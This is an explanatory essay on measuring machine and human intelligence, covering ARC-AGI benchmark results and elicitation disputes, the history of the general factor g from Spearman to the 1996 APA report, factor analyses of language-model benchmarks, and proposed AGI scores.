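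The first version remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, the best score was 53.5% according to the foundation, or 55.5% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. In a study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, people recruited online averaged about 64% on a public set of the puzzles.

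ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds, up from 30. The winning contest entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models scored higher but cost more. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30, ARC Prize reported. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the final contest on this version with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics processors in twelve hours.

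Prior training helped a great deal. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in its prompt to the correct colours, although the prompt didn't mention colours. It must therefore have seen ARC material before. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. Gemini's use of the colours is good evidence of exposure but doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

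In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The network can't hold a conversation or write a program, so scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require anything most people would call general intelligence. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

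The first version kept much of its intended meaning until 2024, and it showed the arrival of models that reason step by step earlier than most other benchmarks. The second lost that meaning within about a year and a half. High scores on both now show that a system can solve new puzzles of a kind it has practised, as a person can after learning the rules behind Raven's matrices. Chollet had wanted to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

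### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

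A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A game that only one person in ten can complete would have a 26% chance of passing that check, so the average person would score well below 100%. The human baseline for a level also comes only from people who finished it. All of them took the test in San Francisco, where most people have probably played a video game, so the results don't show that the games need only core knowledge.

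Models went from almost nothing to a perfect score in nine months:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

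The last column comes from a dispute over elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the score in OpenAI's own runs from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

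ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% on the other, at about $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to news reports that compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in a few weeks.

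That article's headline goes too far. The memory system preserves the model's reasoning but contains no advice about the games, and the human players could also remember why they had made their last move. The higher score is therefore the better answer to Chollet's question. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, though a model may do well on it partly because it writes better notes to itself.

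Software written for these particular games can raise a model's score. With one such program, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games. The foundation does not count scores on those games, and has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

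Perception may also affect the scores, as it did with Army Beta. People see a coloured picture, while models receive a grid of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, more than planning, determines the results. The foundation disagrees, because models given the right strategy have solved games in the same format. That shows they can read the grid, but the format could still lower their scores.

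Version 3's scores have probably kept their meaning better than version 2's, because its private games differ more from anything developers could practise on. But developers have had since March to train on similar games, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Giving models finished beforehand a new set of games, built on different ideas, would help show whether version 3's scores still mean what they did.

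ARC Prize is instead preparing a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether systems can invent new ideas. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a measure of adapting to unfamiliar interactive settings. This is construct drift, but the foundation announces each change and numbers the versions. A reader who sees only "a record score on ARC-AGI" can't tell which of these abilities was tested.

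## Spearman, Thurstone and the general factor

Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test look very different, yet people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. This is also true of arithmetic, memory for digits and nearly every other mental test. The average correlation between tests, across a wide range of them, is about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They rarely dispute that it exists, but they have disagreed about its cause since 1904.

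### Spearman's single factor

Charles Spearman, who took up psychology after a career in the British army, compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell similar sounds, weights and shades apart. Among boys at a preparatory school, he reported correlations from 0.83, between classics and French, down to 0.40, between music and telling pitches apart. He explained the pattern with one general factor, g. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the mean, then

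score = loading × g + specific part

The loading is the test's correlation with g. The specific part covers any skill that only this test requires, along with noise. If the specific parts have nothing to do with each other, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, matrices 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5:

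| | Arithmetic | Matrices | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Matrices | | | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

Because the six correlations come from only four loadings, they constrain one another. If we divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' correlations, the result is the same however we choose the pairs. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, because each contains every loading once. A researcher who has only the correlations can check for this pattern and then recover the loadings. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, and the square root of that is the loading, 0.8.

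Spearman's own figures fit only roughly. Two of the products are 0.31 and 0.34 for classics, English, pitch and music, but 0.37 and 0.46 for classics, French, mathematics and pitch. With so few boys, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

Factor analysis applies the same idea to any number of tests. A computer searches for the loadings whose products come closest to all the observed correlations. Squaring the loadings in the example shows that g accounts for 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the variance in the four tests, or 43.5% on average. In human test batteries, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

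Other methods give higher figures for the same data. Principal component analysis doesn't set the specific parts aside, and its first component would account for 57% of the variance in these four tests. Some researchers instead report how much of the shared variance (the part all their factors explain together) the largest factor explains. In this example that would be 100%, because there is only one factor.

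### Thurstone's separate abilities

Louis Thurstone, the critic of mental age, gave 56 tests to 240 students in Chicago. In 1938 he reported several "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers, spatial visualisation and memory. He thought g was little more than an average of them.

A small example shows how both men could account for the same data. Take two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate 0.64, and a verbal test correlates 0.32 with a spatial one. A single factor can't produce these figures, because 0.64 × 0.64 is 0.41 and 0.32 × 0.32 is only 0.10. With two factors, at least three descriptions fit perfectly:

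| Description | Loadings of a verbal test | Loadings of a spatial test | Correlation of the two verbal tests | Correlation of a verbal and a spatial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a verbal–spatial contrast | 0.69 and 0.40 | 0.69 and −0.40 | 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Two unrelated abilities | 0.77 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.77 | 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
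| Two abilities that correlate 0.5 | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.32 |

Statisticians move between these descriptions by rotation. If we plot each test as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates, turning the axes by 45 degrees without moving the points changes the general factor and the contrast into two unrelated abilities. Setting the axes at 60 degrees to each other instead of 90 gives the two related abilities. A researcher can use the correlations to work out how many dimensions are needed, but not to choose the directions of the axes.

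Thurstone rotated the factor axes so that each test loaded highly on as few factors as possible and near zero on the rest, which he called simple structure. This makes the factors easy to interpret, but it is a preference, because other rotations fit the data equally well. Gould later used this freedom of rotation in his argument against g.

Thurstone's students were also a selected group, and selection tends to weaken the correlations that point to a general factor. When he and Thelma Thurstone tested schoolchildren a few years later, the separate abilities were correlated, and he accepted that there could be a general factor behind them.

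In a 1993 book, the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow skills such as spelling at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and g at the top. In the example above, verbal and spatial ability correlate 0.5, so each can have a loading of √0.5, or 0.71, on a general factor. A verbal test then has a loading of 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.57, on that factor. General ability accounts for 32% of the variance in the test, and the part of verbal ability that is independent of general ability accounts for another 32%.

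Carroll's hierarchy includes both Spearman's g and Thurstone's abilities, and most psychologists who work on intelligence tests now use some version of it. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, according to a 2004 study cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. This is evidence against the objection that g might change with every new choice of tests.

### A general factor without a general ability

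Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such energy. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) dates the debate about general intelligence to their dispute.

Thomson supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Say there are 1,000 elements, of which vocabulary uses 640, arithmetic 490, matrices 360 and memory for digits 250. By chance, vocabulary and arithmetic will have about 314 elements in common. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

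314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56

The correlations for the other pairs are 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, exactly the same values that Spearman's loadings produced. But no element is designed to take part in every test, and nothing in the model corresponds to a general ability.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child who knows more words gets more out of an explanation of fractions, and a child who reasons well can work out what unfamiliar words mean. With two abilities, A and B, growth stops when

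level of A = A's own limit + c × level of B

and the same holds for B. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally between children, the final levels have a correlation of 2c / (1 + c²). A modest value of c, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.47, which is typical of human tests.

The evidence for mutualism is mixed. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who took the same tests twice. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa, as the theory predicts. If abilities become linked as they grow, the general factor should also get stronger during childhood. But Gilles Gignac found in 2014 that it was about equally strong from early childhood to old age.

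The theories of Spearman, Thomson and van der Maas can all predict the same table of correlations, so psychologists can't decide between them with a single table. They need to watch abilities develop, or change one ability and see what happens to the others.

### Factor studies of language models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were among the first to do so, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit was poor by the usual standards, which is not surprising with only 29 models.

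Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more data, starting with 3,862 open models and removing near-copies until 591 remained. They expected to find four abilities taken from research on people, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components to forecast how models would do on new tasks. According to Kearns, the first three components captured 97% of the variation in the models' scores.

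Kearns and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* report newer studies, as does *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which uses scores from a public leaderboard. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) uses the same leaderboard but concentrates on leading models and counts a model separately at each reasoning setting.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
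|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% of total variance (principal component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance (principal component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
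| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance |

The methods differ too much for a ranking of these percentages to mean anything. But all the studies found mostly or entirely positive correlations between tests, and the general factor is usually stronger in AI models than in people. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average correlation was 0.73.

Part of the difference comes from reliability. The language-model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, because many contained hundreds or thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests closer to 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting both for noise raises the human average from about 0.47 to 0.61 and the models' average from 0.73 to 0.75, which closes nearly half the gap. The model tests were also more alike, since all used text and none tested spatial ability.

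The general factor in models isn't necessarily the same as the one in people. In people, matrix puzzles are among the tests most closely related to g. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ten models' scores on multiple-choice picture versions of these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish whether the two factors differ, and difficulty reading the pictures may have hidden a correlation.

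*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that 7 of the 10 correlations between its five benchmarks became negative once the first principal component was removed, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills such as knowledge and coding. But most of this pattern is arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the first component leaves each model with five remainders that add up to almost zero, so a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. The average correlation between remainders then has to be about −1/4, and the paper reports −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though individual pairs may still be informative, since mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated.

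### The general factor and model size

Kearns claimed that the general factor mostly stands in for model size. He based this on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, on which 15 of the 19 puzzle sets had their highest loading. Model size alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor, although size was not an input to the analysis.

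He then built a model that includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The remainder is how much better or worse a system is than its size would predict. The capabilities determine the scores, as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns also converted the percentages of correct answers to a scale that allows for guessing and for scores flattening out near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and he found three large ones instead, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond roughly to counting and reading simple formulas, to common sense and sarcasm, and to following many steps. The last appears mainly in the largest models.

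Including size may not have made the difference. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion itself seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also still accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in the new factors. His model predicted scores on held-out puzzles somewhat better than Ruan's method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

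Spearman's product rule gives a rough estimate of how much size can explain. If size were the only thing two tests had in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size. In Kearns's data, size accounts for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on the different puzzles, so its correlations with those scores range from 0.35 to 0.72. Even two puzzles at the top of that range would correlate only 0.52 through size alone, but the average for all pairs was 0.64. When Kearns removed the effect of size directly, the average fell to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people.

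If larger models really are better at most things, size is a cause of general ability and not an alternative explanation for it. This is also a problem for Kearns's argument that the factor is illusory because it follows size. Size can be counted and accounts for half of g, and Spearman would have welcomed such a finding.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a conclusion closer to Spearman's. They compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor with a smaller separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers slightly better than a single factor, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.23. Six unrelated factors had an error of 0.22 but reproduced the correlations less well. Models' scores on the general factor rose consistently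 with model size and barely depended on which questions the researchers sampled.

When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, their more flexible structures still fit well, so a benchmark labelled "reasoning" may not measure a separate reasoning ability. Some training methods did affect benchmarks differently. With the general factor held constant, models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on the instruction-following benchmark but worse on a benchmark of reasoning about stories.

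A strong general factor also doesn't make the top of a leaderboard trustworthy. Hardy and colleagues reranked the models by general factor, after adjusting for model size and submitter. The new ranking correlated 0.86 with the old one. About 90% of the models in the old top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers use the release date instead. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the largest factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the factor may not have weakened at all. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the same kind of adjustment reduced the first component from 90% to 77%. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since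 newer models are better partly because developers have learned how to train them.

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks based on paid work measure something that academic ones don't. The paid-work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule he set in advance. But when he predicted models' scores on each paid-work benchmark from the other benchmarks, three factors accounted for 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. The gain is small, and it reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods. It also appeared for the academic benchmarks, so it supports the view that a single score leaves something out more than the view that paid work needs a special ability.

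### Differences between models and the workings of one

Factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers. If every model gained 20 points on every benchmark, the correlations would stay the same and so would the general factor. A group of very weak models can therefore have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac point out that "artificial general intelligence" usually refers to a level of performance, whereas psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to a pattern of correlations between test scores. They named their factor "artificial general ability" because they were not sure whether it reflected intelligence or what the models had learned from their training text.

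For the same reason, the analysis can miss an ability that every model needs. If all the models in a sample are equally good at reading the questions, reading ability doesn't vary and can't show up as a factor, even though none of them could answer anything without it.

A strong general factor can also appear when nothing inside the systems is general. Suppose 50 companies each sell a system made of four programs that share no code, one each for arithmetic, history, translation and chess. Rich companies buy good versions of all four, and poor companies buy bad ones. Scores on the four subjects will correlate strongly across companies, and a factor analysis will find one dominant factor, which reflects the companies' budgets.

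A correlation across people can even reverse within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. Likewise, a developer can't infer from a general factor across language models that improving one model's mathematics will improve its translation.

Experiments can answer that question. A developer can make two copies of the same model, train one of them further on mathematics, and compare how well the two translate. If the extra training improves translation, mutualism becomes a plausible explanation for at least part of the general factor. Researchers can also switch off part of a network and see which scores fall. If every score falls, that part could be the kind of common cause Spearman had in mind, but it could also be the part that processes the test questions.

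## The dispute over whether g is a real thing, from Gould to 1996

Reification means treating a statistical summary as if it were a thing inside the person. Suppose a psychologist calculates g from a girl's test results and then says she did well because she has a high g. This explains nothing unless the psychologist has evidence about g besides the scores.

People arguing about g often mix up three claims, each stronger than the last, that need different evidence. The first is that g summarizes test scores well, which anyone can check against a table of correlations. The second is that g is a property of people that causes them to do well on many kinds of test. The third is that people are born with a fixed amount of this property. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the other two, or believe that g is a real property that schools help to create.

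### Gould's argument

Gould made the best-known case against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He had already set out much of it in 1980 in The New York Review of Books, where he reviewed an 800-page book by Arthur Jensen on bias in mental tests. Jensen had argued in 1969 that the average IQ difference between Black and white Americans was largely genetic. Gould thought Jensen was relying on the idea that intelligence is a single thing that people have more or less of. His argument against that idea goes roughly like this:

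1. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which is true but unsurprising.
2. Spearman's g is only a line through the middle of those correlations.
3. Thurstone rotated the lines so that they ran close to the separate clusters of verbal and arithmetic tests. They accounted for the data equally well, and g had disappeared.
4. If the same data can produce either a dominant g or no g at all, neither result has to correspond to anything real.
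5. Psychologists therefore have no basis for ranking people on a single scale of intelligence.

Gould accused Thurstone of reifying his separate abilities too. He added that even if g existed, its cause would be unclear, since people might do well on most tests because they inherited an advantage or because they had good schools and enough to eat.

The weak step is the claim that rotation makes g disappear. In the earlier example with two verbal and two spatial tests, two unrelated abilities reproduce the correlations only if each verbal test also has a small loading on spatial ability and each spatial test a small loading on verbal ability. Without those small loadings, the predicted correlation between a verbal and a spatial test would be zero. Rotation therefore spreads what the tests have in common across the two abilities but doesn't remove it. Thurstone's simple structure avoids the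 small loadings only if the two abilities are correlated, and a higher-order g can then account for that correlation.

### The replies of Jensen and Carroll

According to Warne and colleagues, Jensen replied in 1982 that Gould had assembled "a museum collection of scientific fossils" and misrepresented Jensen's views. John Carroll, who proposed the three-level hierarchy of abilities, gave the most detailed answer on factor analysis. Gould had acknowledged that Thurstone came to accept a higher-order g, but wrote that it rarely accounted for more than a small percentage of the information in the tests. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, called this an egregious error and estimated that g typically accounts for about half of the variance a test shares with other tests. The verbal and spatial example gives the same proportion.

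Carroll also denied that factor analysts have to think of factors as physical things. He compared factors to gravity, mass and force, which are abstractions that help physicists explain what they observe. Scientists have often inferred something long before they could observe it. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity in the 1860s by counting pea plants, and biologists didn't learn what genes are made of until the twentieth century. But chemists had earlier inferred that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. In both cases, a different kind of evidence settled the question.

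Carroll showed that rotation doesn't get rid of g, but he didn't show that a single property causes it. He accepted that a factor's causal role is a hypothesis for further research, and that psychologists disagreed about whether g was one trait or a mixture of several. He also warned that a g calculated from mostly verbal tests may be biased towards verbal ability. Thomson's model of many small elements produces the same correlations without any general ability. Gould was therefore right that correlations can't prove g is a real thing in the head, but he went too far in concluding that it isn't real.

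None of this helps to decide whether g is innate. As Carroll pointed out, factor analysis can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

Reviewers in the popular press mostly praised Gould's book, while those in scientific journals were more critical. Some critics blamed his left-wing politics, which he discussed openly in the revised edition. His politics may explain why he wrote the book, but they don't affect whether his argument about rotation works.

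### The Bell Curve and two statements by experts

The argument became a national controversy in 1994, when the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which spent 14 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Herrnstein and Murray argued that g was real and substantially heritable, and that it increasingly determined who succeeded in the United States. They thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to the gap between Black and white Americans' test scores. They also wanted to end welfare programmes that they believed encouraged poor women to have children. Gould wrote that nothing in the book angered him more than its failure to justify the claim that g "captures a real property in the head".

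That December, the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 researchers including Jensen and Carroll. They described intelligence as a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, and said that tests measure it well. They put its heritability between 0.4 and 0.8, and added that the research neither required nor ruled out any particular social policy. Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign. Of the 100 who answered in time, 48 declined for various reasons, so the letter is better evidence of its signatories' views than of a consensus.

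The American Psychological Association wanted a report that all sides could use. It appointed 11 psychologists under Ulric Neisser. They included at least two who had signed the letter, Thomas Bouchard and John Loehlin, and two prominent critics of g, Stephen Ceci and Robert Sternberg. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996) presented the group's unanimous conclusions and made no recommendations about social policy.

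### What the task force concluded

Neisser and colleagues described a hierarchy with g at the top as the most widely accepted view. They wrote that such a hierarchy was consistent with a common cause but did not prove that one existed. Psychologists had interpreted g as a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, an abstract reasoning ability or a measure of the brain's processing speed.

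They were more confident about what the scores could predict:

| Outcome | Correlation with IQ | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | about 0.50 | about 25% |
| Years of education | about 0.55 | about 30% |
| Job performance | 0.30 to 0.50 | 9% to 25% |
| Adult social status | about 0.5 | about 25% |
| Income | about 0.4 | about 17% |
| Juvenile offences in a Danish sample | −0.19 | under 4% |

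IQ is linked to social status partly because colleges and professions select people by test scores and grades. Family background doesn't fully explain the link, since the brother with the higher IQ in adolescence usually reaches the higher status. But scores can mislead badly when applied to groups. Chinese Americans in the studies that Flynn analysed had an average IQ slightly below 100. In the 1980 census, 55% of employed Chinese Americans had managerial, professional or technical jobs, compared with 34% of white Americans. Flynn calculated that a white group would have needed an average IQ of almost 120 to do as well.

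Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Neisser and colleagues put it at about 0.45 for children's IQs and about 0.75 by late adolescence. In five studies, the IQs of adult identical twins raised apart correlated between 0.68 and 0.78. Few very poor families took part in such research, so the figures may not hold for the whole population.

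The evidence supports a large genetic influence on differences in IQ between individuals, but it contradicts the idea that a person's IQ is fixed at birth. Highly heritable traits can still change. Average heights have risen even though height is highly heritable, and vocabulary is substantially heritable even though people learn every word they know. The clearest evidence that IQ can change came from a Virginia county that closed its schools for several years in the 1960s to avoid integration. Black children there, most of whom had no formal education during that time, lost about six IQ points for each year they missed.

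The average IQ gap between Black and white Americans was about 15 points, though it may have been shrinking. Neisser and colleagues concluded that no simple bias in the tests had caused it. Matching people on income and education reduced the gap but didn't close it. They found little direct evidence about a genetic cause, and what there was did not support one. For example, a study of German children whose fathers were American soldiers found no difference in average IQ between those with Black fathers and those with white fathers.

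High heritability of test scores among white people doesn't settle whether genes explain the difference in average scores between Black and white Americans. Neisser and colleagues cited the biologist Richard Lewontin's example of a farmer who sows the same mixture of seeds in two fields but withholds key nutrients from one. Genes may account for the differences between plants within each field, while the difference between the fields is entirely due to nutrition. They thought it was a matter of personal judgment whether the lives of Black and white Americans differ enough for this comparison to apply.

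"Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns" (1996) ended with a list of unanswered questions. Nobody knew how genes affect intelligence, why their influence grows with age, which parts of the environment matter most, or why test scores were rising. Nobody could explain the gap between Black and white Americans' average scores, or why people who do well on tests tend to be quicker at simple tasks. Psychologists also knew little about creativity, wisdom, practical sense and social sensitivity, which standard tests do not cover.

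### Evidence and criticism since 1996

Later research has partly answered some of these questions. In 2006 William Dickens and Flynn estimated that Black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002, although Jensen and another psychologist, Philippe Rushton, disputed this. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used genetic data from about three million people to calculate a score that predicts 12% to 16% of the variation in years of schooling. The score predicts less well within families, so part of its success probably reflects the homes that parents provide. It also doesn't show how the genes affect schooling.

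Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham found g in 94 of 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries, which strongly supports g as a summary of test scores. Warne and Burningham suggested that researchers study g instead of "intelligence", whose meaning varies between cultures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that studying g would still require value judgments, because researchers would have to decide which narrower abilities to study and why g is important enough to measure.

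The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2026), in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, argues that test makers helped create the agreement between IQ tests by throwing out questions that didn't correlate with the others, even when these seemed like good ways to assess intelligence. He thinks the resulting tests measure one kind of intelligence that helps people succeed in white-collar jobs but is a weak guide to their creativity, judgment or rationality.

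Selecting questions in this way strengthens the correlations within a test, but it can't have created the whole pattern. Spearman found positive correlations between school marks, which no test maker had selected. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget designed his tasks to study how all children learn to reason and had little interest in how they differ. Neisser and colleagues report that results on these tasks still correlate fairly well with standard test scores. Curry's point about what the tests leave out is stronger. In one study that Neisser and colleagues describe, the best bettors on harness races used a complex model with up to seven variables, but their skill was unrelated to their IQ.

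Curry also points out that cognitive scientists don't use IQ to explain how minds work. This is a good reason not to think of g as a part of the brain, but something can be a real property of a system without being one of its parts. An engineer can explain how an engine works without mentioning horsepower, but engines still differ in horsepower.

### A single score for machine intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the same comparison for AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To measure it, they adapt Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which merges Carroll's hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an influential version of the theory lists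 16 broad abilities below g, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

They score a system on ten abilities, each worth 10%:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
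| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old. The tasks include answering questions about everyday physics, remembering a conversation from the day before and telling which of two notes is higher. The set of questions is not fixed, so evaluators can use the best tests available, but two evaluators may give the same system different scores.

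Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The score also depends on how they divided the abilities. They merged the older list's general and specialised knowledge into one ability and split its long-term memory into two. Under the older division, GPT-5 would have scored about 64%, assuming it did equally well on both kinds of knowledge.

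A rival measure shows how little the theory settles about the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system with perfect cognitive scores that could not sense or move would get 50% on this measure. A system that could see and hear but not touch or move could get 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

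*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a good reason to borrow a list of abilities from psychology: developers can't drop the ones their system is bad at. But it notes that although the theory is independent of AI, later decisions about weights and tests aren't. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts.

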